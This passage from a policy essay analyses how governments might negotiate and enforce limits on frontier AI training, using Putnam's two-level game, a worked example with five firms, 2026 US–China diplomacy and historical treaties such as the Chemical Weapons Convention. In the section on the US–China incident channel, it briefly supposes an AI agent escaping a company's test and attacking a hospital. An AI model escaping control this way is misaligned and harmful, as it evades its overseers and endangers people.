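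A government may also pass the law and then protect its companies from it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site where they suspect a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* says the American law implementing the convention lets the president block such inspections and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Congress included these limits to protect national security. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that blocking inspections contradicts the duty the United States accepted when it joined.

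The temptation to claim a national security exception would be greater with AI, because a frontier model can be a military asset as well as a commercial one. A president could plausibly argue for keeping foreign inspectors away from almost any large training run. If the treaty allowed such an exception at all, it would have to let other members respond when a country used it, for instance by suspending their own limits. That threat might discourage false claims, but it would also put the whole agreement at risk whenever a claim was genuine.

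Companies can also move, or work through foreign subsidiaries. Article VII makes each state extend its criminal law to its citizens abroad, but this requirement mentions only "natural persons", so a state doesn't have to apply that law to its companies overseas. The country where a subsidiary operates has to regulate it instead. This sometimes works well. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that deals with the chemical industry, said that the OPCW's first 300 or so industry inspections included foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Inspectors visited those subsidiaries before they visited the companies' plants in the United States.

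Regulating companies through the countries where they operate works only if those countries have joined the agreement. In May 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. If the United Arab Emirates stayed outside an agreement, the United States would need a law covering training runs by American companies and their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. It could also make compliance a condition for exporting the chips. A company that also moved its headquarters abroad might escape the law, but it would still face the export condition, at least until it could buy equally good chips elsewhere. The EU's rules are harder to avoid for a company that wants European customers, because they apply to products offered in the EU wherever they were developed.

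None of this binds a developer if its home state never joins and it does not need the members' chips or customers. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and visa bans against such states and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects. They estimate that a deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

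### Should governments enforce the laws they have first?

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit campaign group in Berlin, argues that enforcing existing law is better than spending years on treaty talks. Treaties can be slow to take effect. More than seven years passed between the first signatures of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the first American industry inspections, whereas the European Commission can investigate a model this year. Talks can also give governments an excuse not to use the powers they already have, and a regulator that has never fined an AI company at home is unlikely to become strict because a treaty requires it.

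The main reply is that one country's law does not bind its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but a company willing to give up European customers can still train that model in Texas or Shenzhen, and an accident there could harm Europeans. AlgorithmWatch's argument is therefore much stronger for harms that happen where people use a product, such as discrimination by a hiring system, than for the risks of training the most capable models.

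Governments can do some of both. A regulator would need largely the same staff, tests and legal powers to enforce a treaty as it needs to enforce today's law, so a country that builds them now would lose less time after signing. The hardest law to pass early is a cap on training. It would hold back the country's own developers while their foreign rivals kept going, and the governments with the most important developers would have the most to lose by going first.

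## How does a government bargain abroad and with its own firms at once?

A government that does not want to limit its own developers first can ask other governments to act at the same time. Its negotiators then need terms that foreign governments will accept and that their own government can carry out at home, where AI companies have lawyers, money and allies in the legislature. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988).

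### The two levels

In Putnam's account, governments bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement at Level I, and people at home decide whether to accept it at Level II. He calls this second step ratification, whether or not it involves a formal vote. For example, if a government promises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to cut spending and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. AI companies could similarly block a restraint agreement by fighting the law that would carry it out.

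A government's win-set is the set of international deals that would get the necessary approval at home. The people who give that approval, at Level II, can only accept or reject a deal, because any change would need the other government's consent. They therefore compare it with having no agreement, rather than with the agreement they would have written themselves. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

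Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to spend an extra 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. Each policy already had supporters inside the government that promised it, but they had been losing the argument at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately wanted.

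Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary at Bonn but would have failed without domestic supporters. By the same reasoning, a foreign government asking Washington for limits on AI would do better if some American officials and companies already wanted them.

### What makes a win-set large or small

The size of a win-set depends first on what people would lose without a deal. Those who would lose little will accept fewer deals, so Putnam expects self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. An AI company that thinks it is winning the race may be happy with no agreement, while one that is falling behind or fears a catastrophe has more reason to accept a deal it dislikes.

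Disagreement at home can make a deal easier. Suppose governments are choosing between a cap on training and compulsory tests before release. In State A, 45% of those who must approve would accept only the cap, 45% would accept only the tests, and 10% would accept either. Each option has 55% support, so State A's negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side prefers. If 90% would accept only the cap and 10% would accept either, the negotiator can agree only to the cap.

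A government's win-set, the range of agreements it could get approved at home, also depends on its institutions. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members can block one. A simple-majority rule would enlarge the American win-set. Congress dealt with a related problem in a 1974 law that guaranteed trade deals a vote without amendments. The law also set up committees for industries to advise the negotiators. Putnam thinks these committees made interest groups face the consequences of their demands, which is an argument for consulting AI companies before the text is final.

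Finally, negotiators can change a win-set themselves. They often do this with a side payment, a benefit that persuades someone to support a deal they would otherwise oppose. Carter offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty approved. According to Putnam, the value of a side payment depends only on how much it raises the chance of ratification. A small favour to an undecided senator can therefore achieve more than a large one to someone who has already decided.

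### Why a small win-set helps and hurts

A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that a tougher deal would fail at home. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the win-set is too small, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, and there is no deal.

Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate their difficulties at home. Their best claim is that the proposed deal will pass but one slightly better for the other side will not. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany, and together they convinced Schmidt that the United States could not free oil prices at once but could do so by 1981. An AI executive could support an American negotiator's claims in the same way. But foreign governments have little way of checking what the executive tells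 them, and the executive's company would gain from a weaker limit.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but decides to cheat. In involuntary defection, it wants to keep its word but cannot get the necessary approval at home. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

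Inspectors help against cheating, but they can't make a legislature pass a law. A government that suspects its partner will fail to pass the law may refuse the deal or ask for more in return. If the partner breaks the deal, the government may also find it hard to tell whether the partner cheated or couldn't pass the law, because a government that has cheated can blame its legislature.

### An example with five firms

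Two states are negotiating over how strictly to limit frontier AI, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). State B will accept nothing below 4. State A has five frontier AI companies, and the strictest limits they would accept are 3, 5, 6, 6 and 8. State A's government will agree to anything its companies approve.

If every company has to sign, the strictest limit State A can agree to is 3, because the most reluctant company would refuse anything stricter. State B won't accept less than 4, so there is no deal, even though four of the five companies would have accepted 4.

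If a majority is enough, the government needs three companies to agree. Three accept 6, but only one accepts anything stricter, so the ceiling is 6 and any deal from 4 to 6 is possible.

If State A needs the support of four companies, the strictest possible deal falls to 5. Suppose the two governments always settle halfway between the mildest and strictest possible deals. They settle on 5 if State A needs three companies and on 4.5 if it needs four. State A's negotiator therefore gets a milder limit by needing more support at home. But if he also needs the fifth company, no deal is possible.

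| Who has to agree in State A | State A's ceiling | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Any three companies | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Any four companies | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| All five | 3 | None |
| All five, after paying the most reluctant to accept 5 | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| All except the most reluctant | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Suppose that all five companies must sign and that each point above a company's ceiling costs it $1 billion. State A can make a side payment of $1 billion to the most reluctant company to accept 4, which makes exactly one deal possible. For $2 billion, the company will accept 5. Paying it a third billion achieves nothing by itself, because the next company's ceiling is 5. Reaching 6 would cost a total of $4 billion, with $3 billion going to the first company and $1 billion to the second.

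If three companies are enough, paying the most reluctant one wastes money, because the government doesn't need its vote. To raise the ceiling from 6 to 7, the government should pay $1 billion to each of the two companies that will accept no more than 6. Putnam makes the same point about undecided senators. But once companies know that reluctance pays, the one that would accept 5 has a reason to say it can accept only 3.

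Leaving out the most reluctant company gives the same range of deals as paying it $2 billion, and it costs the government nothing. But if the agreement binds only the companies that sign it, the excluded company can keep training while its rivals hold back, which might frighten them. If the company that would have accepted 5 now refuses to go above 3, the deal is lost again. State A could avoid this by passing a law that binds all five companies, but then it wouldn't need any of their signatures.

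Requiring every company to sign is risky even when each is likely to agree. If six companies decide independently and each is 90% likely to sign, the chance that all six sign is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If only four had to sign, the chance of success would be about 98%. For a 90% chance of getting all six, each company would need to be about 98% likely to sign.

Companies watch each other when deciding whether to sign. If all six copied one leader who was 90% likely to sign, the chance of getting them all would be 90%, rather than the 53% expected if each decided independently. Six companies all signed the White House Accord, but they did so alongside the president, and the text required little of them. If an agreement set a real limit on training, a company might prefer to stay out because its rivals had signed, which could push the chance below 53%.

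### The other sides of the triangle

In the example, companies deal only with their own government. But *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991), using studies of Brazil, Malaysia and Kenya, describes how diplomacy has become triangular, with states bargaining with each other and with firms, and firms bargaining with each other.

*Revisiting Rival States* (Stopford, 2005) recalls that by the late 1980s states were competing for wealth more than for territory, and that many had gone from treating multinational companies with suspicion to offering them generous incentives. Middlebury's *Strange*, a summary of a 1992 article by Susan Strange, attributes the companies' bargaining power to cheaper transport and communications, which let them choose where to produce, so governments had to persuade them to come.

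Three kinds of bargaining affect a restraint agreement. The United States and China can negotiate a limit. A company can bargain with its own government over that limit, and with a foreign government over where to build its next data centre, as OpenAI did with the United Arab Emirates. Companies can also agree with each other on common tests, if competition law allows it.

A bargain on one side of the triangle can change the result on another. In the example, a country outside the agreement might offer the most reluctant company cheap electricity, which might lower the company's ceiling from 3 to 2. If the other four companies offered to share their safety research with it, its ceiling might rise to 4, making a deal possible.

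Governments can also bargain with groups inside another country. Putnam describes how the IMF's negotiator in Italy in 1977 met the unions and left-wing parties that opposed its demands, then reshaped the proposal around investment and recovery without giving up the short-term cuts. A foreign minister who wants stricter AI limits might similarly ask American companies which terms they would support before taking a proposal to Washington.

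The idea that firms can leave applies only partly to frontier AI companies, because their best engineers may not want to follow the data centres abroad. Threatening to leave probably helps an AI company more when it wants a tax break than when it wants to escape a limit on training.

### What the example leaves out

The example treats strictness as a single number. Real negotiators would also have to settle how inspections work, how long the limit lasts and which chips each country can buy. Bargaining over these issues too can make agreement easier, because a company might accept a stricter limit in return for better protection of its secrets. But it can also divide companies in new ways. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips to China, for instance, while Amodei wants tighter controls on those sales.

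The companies' ceilings are also fixed in the example, but in reality they depend on what others do. Anthropic has said it expects to slow down if its main rivals verifiably do the same. A company that would accept only 3 on its own might accept 6 if every serious competitor, including those in China, had to obey the same limit. Negotiators could therefore make the limit take effect only once it covers all the leading developers.

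In the example, only State A's companies vote, and their votes count equally. Legislators, voters, the armed forces and other industries would also want a say in a real agreement. State B would have its own win-set and some of the same domestic problems. Even if every company and legislator in both countries approved, the governments would still have to enforce the limit.

The largest omission is what State A's government itself would accept. If its president would accept nothing above 2, it wouldn't matter how much his companies would accept.

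### What American companies did with their money in 2026

AI companies and their leaders spent heavily on the American midterm elections of 3 November, and they disagreed about regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot legally coordinate their advertising with candidates.

The two main networks spent at least $117 million between them, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026):

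- **Public First** spent more than $63 million to elect supporters of stricter regulation. Anthropic and Amodei were among its backers. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won.
- **Leading the Future** spent at least $54 million on supporters of light federal regulation. Its backers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, by a count made before every race had a result.

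Many of the second group's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI, so its better success rate doesn't mean that voters preferred its policies. The two groups backed opposite sides in the congressional race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

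OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. He and his wife gave $50 million in all, mostly to Republican campaigns (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, although he has many interests besides AI.

These donors were mostly fighting over domestic law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes groups that wanted to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who proposed them. The money still affects a future restraint agreement because it helps determine who will vote on the law to implement the agreement.

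The spending may have backfired. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. Miller and colleagues found that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

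Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, and Senator Ed Markey promised to issue many subpoenas to technology executives. Putnam warned that publicity usually shrinks a country's win-set, the range of agreements it could ratify at home, because it brings in people who would lose little if the talks failed. AI may be an exception, since many of those people are afraid of the technology. But a treaty would need some Republican votes to reach two thirds of the Senate.

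The split among the companies helps a president who wants a deal. He could point to Anthropic as a counterexample when OpenAI's president said that the industry opposed regulation. Requiring every company to sign would remove this advantage by letting the most reluctant one block the deal.

### What Washington can offer and threaten

The federal government can threaten a company with orders like the one it gave Anthropic in June, or with its control over chip exports.

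Washington can also offer the companies several concessions that would cost it little money. The companies have asked for an exemption from competition law, and many of them would like a single light federal law to replace the states' rules. Washington can also spare American firms from its chip controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

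Any of these offers could win over a company but lose votes in Congress. If the president offered to cancel the states' AI laws in return for the industry's support, he would be asking Wiener and Rutinel to vote against their own work. A narrow antitrust exemption would probably offend fewer people.

In late 2026, however, the companies were probably not the main obstacle to a deal. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which means he would accept less restraint than Anthropic would. His view may partly reflect what his donors want.

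### Chinese firms and their government

Chinese developers are less able to oppose their government in public. They can't fund a rival party or defeat a legislator who wants to regulate them, and they need official approval to offer many AI services to the public. Beijing could probably order Alibaba and DeepSeek to stop a training run without first persuading them.

This makes Beijing's promises easier to carry out, but it also weakens one of its bargaining tactics. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot credibly claim that domestic pressure prevents them from making a concession. Chinese negotiators would have trouble persuading anyone that opposition from a company like Moonshot AI prevented them from making one.

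Ratification still happens in undemocratic countries. Putnam's example is Japan in 1930, when the armed forces had a special role in approving a naval treaty. In China, the army, the ministries and the chip industry could each have reasons to resist a limit on AI. Outsiders would find that resistance harder to see than a super PAC's, so an American negotiator might not know how large China's win-set was.

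Looser chip controls are the obvious concession for Washington to offer in return for a cap on training, because Chinese developers want better chips. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The November rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries.

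Such a trade has two problems. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, so access to that model might not be worth much to them. Better chips would be worth more, but they would also make the cap easier to break. The United States would need to see where the chips went, for example by selling them only to data centres that inspectors could visit.

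### The September dialogue

The two governments are still far from negotiating a cap. During President Xi's visit to Washington in late September, they set up what the White House calls the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet doesn't define "incident".

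The United States would presumably tell China if an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese hospital. It is less clear whether China would hear about a model that had tried to escape and failed. The company would know first in either case, so any warning channel between the two governments depends on what each requires its companies to report.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Bessent was more ambitious, saying in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

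The companies could help with this because they know how the tests work. But sharing their testing methods doesn't limit anyone's training runs, and a detailed test for dangerous cyber skills could also help the other side's developers build those skills into their models.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In October, officials discussed AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

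The clearest result of the talks was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both armies follow it, the understanding would not limit how capable a model either country's companies may build.

The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's official account said China and the United States would cooperate more on AI and that AI should always remain under human control. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulation. Neither side announced a limit on training, a capability threshold or a system of inspections.

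Putnam's two-level game explains some of what happened around the meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader since taking office in 2013. James Chen, a scholar of diplomacy quoted by CNA, said Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterms. Putnam would have expected the gesture, because a leader who is popular at home can get more agreements approved there, which helps his negotiating partner.

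Analysts also worried about involuntary defection, though they didn't use the term. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing Congress. If he offered China better chips in return for a limit on AI, Congress could ban the sale. A bill introduced in April would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Guo also thought that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely. A scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had exposed a fight within Trump's cabinet, and Chinese officials no longer knew whom to talk to.

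Nvidia had been closer to the presidents' diplomacy than most companies. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), he resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China. China called the spying allegations groundless, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised. Whether or not the allegations were true, a government that brings executives to sensitive talks has to consider their contacts as well as their expertise.

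### Plans for the G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) places the summit at Trump National Doral, a resort the president's family owns. The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists AI and other new technologies as the third main subject, after deregulation and energy.

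A restraint agreement is not on that agenda. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). That position conflicts with the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of several G20 members had backed.

Companies have taken part in the preparations. *Musk, Altman, Huang to speak at G20 tech meeting* (Mullick, 2026) lists three executives on the programme of a meeting about AI regulation and new technologies. In November the US Chamber of Commerce hosted three days of talks in Washington for the B20, the G20's business forum. *B20 Summit Opens in Washington* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) gives the subjects as trade, investment and growth. Companies could advise governments at both meetings, but the published plans for Miami give them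 no vote and no text to sign.

Any progress on AI is more likely to come from the meeting between Trump and Xi, though they will have more urgent business there. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January, days after the new Congress convenes, and the two countries have not finished a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. They could combine trade and AI in one package, much as the leaders at Bonn combined subjects, so that farmers or exporters who gained from the trade terms would support a package that also limited AI. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

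## Does including companies speed up or slow down a deal?

President Trump and six American companies went from an idea to the signed White House Accord in about a week in September 2026, while Washington and Beijing had not begun to negotiate a limit on AI training by early December. But the accord is not legally binding and does not limit any training run, so a fair comparison of deals with and without companies has to consider what they achieve as well as how soon people sign them.

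### Four measures and two claims

Four measures cover most of what matters:

1. *Time to an agreed text* runs from the first negotiating session to the day the negotiators adopt the text.
2. *Time to binding effect* runs from the same session to the day the agreement first binds somebody in law.
3. *Strictness* is how far the agreement makes people depart from what they would have done anyway.
4. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant actors that the agreement reaches, such as producers, tankers or AI developers.

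An agreement can do well on one measure because it does badly on another. For example, six companies can agree within days if they drop every clause that any of them dislikes. How long a deal appears to take also depends on the starting date chosen. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, about nine months after their first session, but scientists had warned about those chemicals more than 12 years before that session.

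Bayer argues that including industry saves time. Hesitant states and their formal procedures delay agreements, she says, and companies can speed them up because they want access to global markets. The opposing claim is that each added party brings its own objections, and that when everyone must agree, the least willing party decides how strict the text is.

Bayer's main example is the IEEE, an engineers' association whose standards include Wi-Fi. It shows that companies from rival countries can agree. It is less convincing about speed, since the IEEE took six years, from 2003 to 2009, to finish one version of Wi-Fi, 802.11n. Every maker of laptops and routers also gains from a common Wi-Fi standard, because devices that can't connect to each other are hard to sell. But a company that obeys a cap on AI training falls behind if its rivals ignore it. Better evidence would come from agreements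 that required companies to give something up.

### Six cases

The table compares five treaty negotiations with TOVALOP, a 1969 agreement among tanker owners to pay for oil spills. TOVALOP had no formal first session, so its times start from the shipwreck that prompted it.

| Case | Industry's role | Time to text | Time to binding effect | Strictness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Consulted; US producers backed some limits | 9 months | 2 years 1 month | High: rich countries halve their use | At least two thirds of world use at first, later every state |
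| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Consulted; hosted trial inspections | 12 years | 17 years | Very high: a ban with inspections | 87 states at first, now 193 |
| Biological weapons protocol (1995–2001) | Consulted; US drug industry opposed routine visits | None after 6½ years | None | Draft had declarations and visits | None |
| Tobacco convention (2003) | Heard, then kept at a distance | 2 years 7 months | 4 years 4 months | Moderate: warnings and advertising bans | 40 states needed at first, later more than 180 |
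| Plastics treaty | Observers, with divided views | None by February 2026, after 3 years 2 months | None | Still disputed | None |
| TOVALOP (1969) | Wrote it and accepted its duties | 1 year 10 months | 2 years 7 months | Low: some clean-up costs, up to $10 million | About half of tanker tonnage at first, later nearly all |

### When producers could live with a limit

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. American producers fought regulation for most of the following decade. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, backed an international limit. So did DuPont, the world's largest producer. Talks on a protocol began that December, and governments adopted it on 16 September 1987.

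The industry's change of position probably helped, because it weakened the main domestic opposition to the American negotiators. But the states agreed on stricter limits than the companies had offered. The Alliance had supported only a limit on the growth of production capacity, while the Protocol required rich countries to cut their CFC consumption by half within about a decade. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the negotiations ended, when a new scientific report confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning.

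DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept a limit. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it expected to have substitutes within about five years if there was a market for them. The substitutes would cost more, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while European producers carried on, and American firms did not want another rule that didn't apply to their competitors.

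AI companies share the last of these reasons, since a developer that expects strict laws in California or the EU may prefer a limit that also covers its rivals. The other reasons apply less well to them. A company whose business is building ever more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell if governments cap training, unless customers will pay more for models with proven safeguards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 12 years to negotiate, from the creation of a working group in 1980 to the final text in September 1992. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and from the late 1980s governments ran trial inspections at working plants to test whether inspectors could look for weapons without learning trade secrets. Most of the delay had little to do with industry. The Soviet Union, for example, did not accept compulsory inspections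 at short notice until 1987.

Chemical companies had their clearest effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention after its text was finished. In September 1996 the Senate's Republican leader withdrew a planned vote on ratification, which would probably have failed. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for the treaty, warning that American companies could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out, because members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

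That was only seven votes more than the necessary two thirds, so the companies may have made the difference. But the difference may also have come from Bob Dole, the 1996 Republican presidential candidate, who endorsed the treaty the day before the vote, or from the 28 conditions the Senate attached to its approval. The industry supported the treaty partly because negotiators had written a trade rule that made staying out expensive, which gave companies in undecided countries a reason to lobby for joining.

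### When companies had secrets to lose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In January 1995 its member states began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, which represents large drug companies, opposed routine visits because inspectors might learn how those companies made valuable products. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, telling the other negotiators it saw no way to repair it, and the talks soon collapsed.

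A chemical company can show an inspector its pesticide tanks without revealing much, but a few living cells may contain most of what a drug company needs to protect. Drug companies also had less to lose if the talks failed, because they did not expect a trade penalty like the one in the chemical treaty.

The US government had its own objections. It feared that visits would expose its research on defences against biological weapons, and it doubted that they would catch a small hidden laboratory. Other countries wanted looser export controls in return for accepting the protocol, and the US refused to loosen them. The Bush administration might well have rejected the draft even if drug companies had liked it. But because the drug companies opposed it, no powerful American industry lobbied to save the protocol the way chemical companies had lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

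Frontier AI is closer to biology on this point, because model weights are so valuable to thieves. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, and that governments are very unlikely to get it. They note that companies refused early access even to the first AI safety institutes. They also expect authoritarian states to cheat, and think the United States would be foolish to bind itself. If they are right about what governments want, no way of including companies would produce a binding treaty.

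Their point about access is easier to test than their point about cheating. Before agreeing on any limit, governments could run trial inspections at a few data centres now, as they did at chemical plants. Companies would have to cooperate but would not have to sign a treaty or get a vote on one. If inspectors could confirm how much computing a site had done without seeing the model, the strongest commercial objection would be much weaker. If they couldn't, negotiators would at least find out before spending six years on a text.

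### When governments kept companies at a distance

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is the best evidence that governments can conclude a treaty quickly against the wishes of the industry it restricts. The organization's members began negotiating it in October 2000. Tobacco companies gave evidence at a public hearing that month but had no part in the drafting. The members adopted the text unanimously in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005. Article 5.3 requires parties to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests.

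The industry still had influence through governments. Japan's finance ministry owned most of Japan Tobacco, and China's delegation included officials from its state tobacco monopoly. The text also shows signs of compromise. It calls for a comprehensive ban on advertising, but only as far as each country's constitution allows, and it leaves tax rates to each country. The United States signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

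Tobacco companies were easier to exclude for two reasons. Lawsuits in the 1990s had forced them to release internal documents showing that they had misled the public, so few ministers wanted to be seen taking their advice. A health ministry also doesn't need a company's help to print a warning on a packet or raise a tax. An AI regulator would need much more technical help, at least at first, to check what is happening inside a data centre.

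The plastics talks began in November 2022 and were meant to finish by the end of 2024. Negotiators missed that deadline in Busan, and another session in Geneva in August 2025 also ended without an agreed text. At a one-day meeting in February 2026, they did little more than elect a new chair. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, counted 234 lobbyists for fossil fuel and chemical companies at the Geneva session.

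The number of lobbyists doesn't prove that they caused the failure. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers opposed limits on making plastic, and would have had reason to even if no lobbyists had attended. More than 100 countries supported such limits in Busan, but the talks worked by consensus, so the opponents could block them. Industry was also divided. Unilever and Nestlé belong to a business coalition that wants binding global rules, partly because uniform rules would be easier to follow. A negotiator who treated industry as a single party would have missed these allies.

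### When companies wrote the agreement themselves

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments began work on a treaty about who should pay for such spills, but seven oil companies reached an agreement first. In January 1969 they signed the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP), which took effect that October, once the owners of about half the world's tanker tonnage had joined.

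States adopted the Civil Liability Convention on 29 November 1969, less than two months after TOVALOP took effect. The companies gained most of their lead afterwards, because the treaty needed ratifications and did not enter into force until June 1975. By then the tanker owners' promises had been binding for more than five years. Those promises were enforceable because TOVALOP, despite the word "voluntary" in its name, was a contract that provided for arbitration.

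The treaty was stricter than TOVALOP, the companies' contract. TOVALOP at first covered only governments' clean-up costs, and an owner could avoid paying by proving that the spill was not its fault. The treaty also covered damage to private property, and it made owners pay in most cases regardless of fault. TOVALOP capped payments at $100 per ton of the ship's size, while the treaty capped them at about $134. For a ship like the Torrey Canyon, of about 61,000 tons, those caps come to roughly $6.1 million and $8.2 million.

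This case supports Bayer more than the others do, but it was an easy one for industry. Owners could insure against the payments and pass the cost on to their customers, and none of them had to carry less oil. They also knew that governments were preparing a treaty and that coastal states might pass harsher laws. An AI company could similarly agree to compensate the victims of an accident, and might be able to insure against those payments. A promise to stop training is harder to insure, because no payout would restore a lost lead over a competitor.

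### The AI texts on the same measures

The table below scores coverage against a fixed list of 12 relevant developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Mistral and Cohere. Their home governments are the United States, China, France and Canada. The Call for Control, which only political leaders backed, is an example of what governments did without companies.

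| Text | Time to text | Binding effect | Strictness | Developers | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Probably under 7 months, counting from the previous summit | None | A promise to stop, at thresholds companies set | 9 of 12 | None |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Not public | None | Asks for compulsory tests and a new institution | None | 1 of 4 |
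| White House Accord (September 2026) | About a week | None | Audits and board oversight | 5 of 12 | 1 of 4 |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | Not public | None | Disclosure and means of shutdown | 5 of 12 | 2 of 4 |

The coverage figures are rough because they count Cohere and OpenAI equally, but they show that the later texts reached fewer developers than the Seoul commitments did. The later texts also called for less restraint. The Paris Call did not go further than the Seoul commitments, which is evidence against the idea that signing company texts gradually prepares developers for stricter promises.

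The accord's origins help explain both its speed and its weakness. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for President Xi. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of POLITICO's sources said he and administration officials had helped shape the text.

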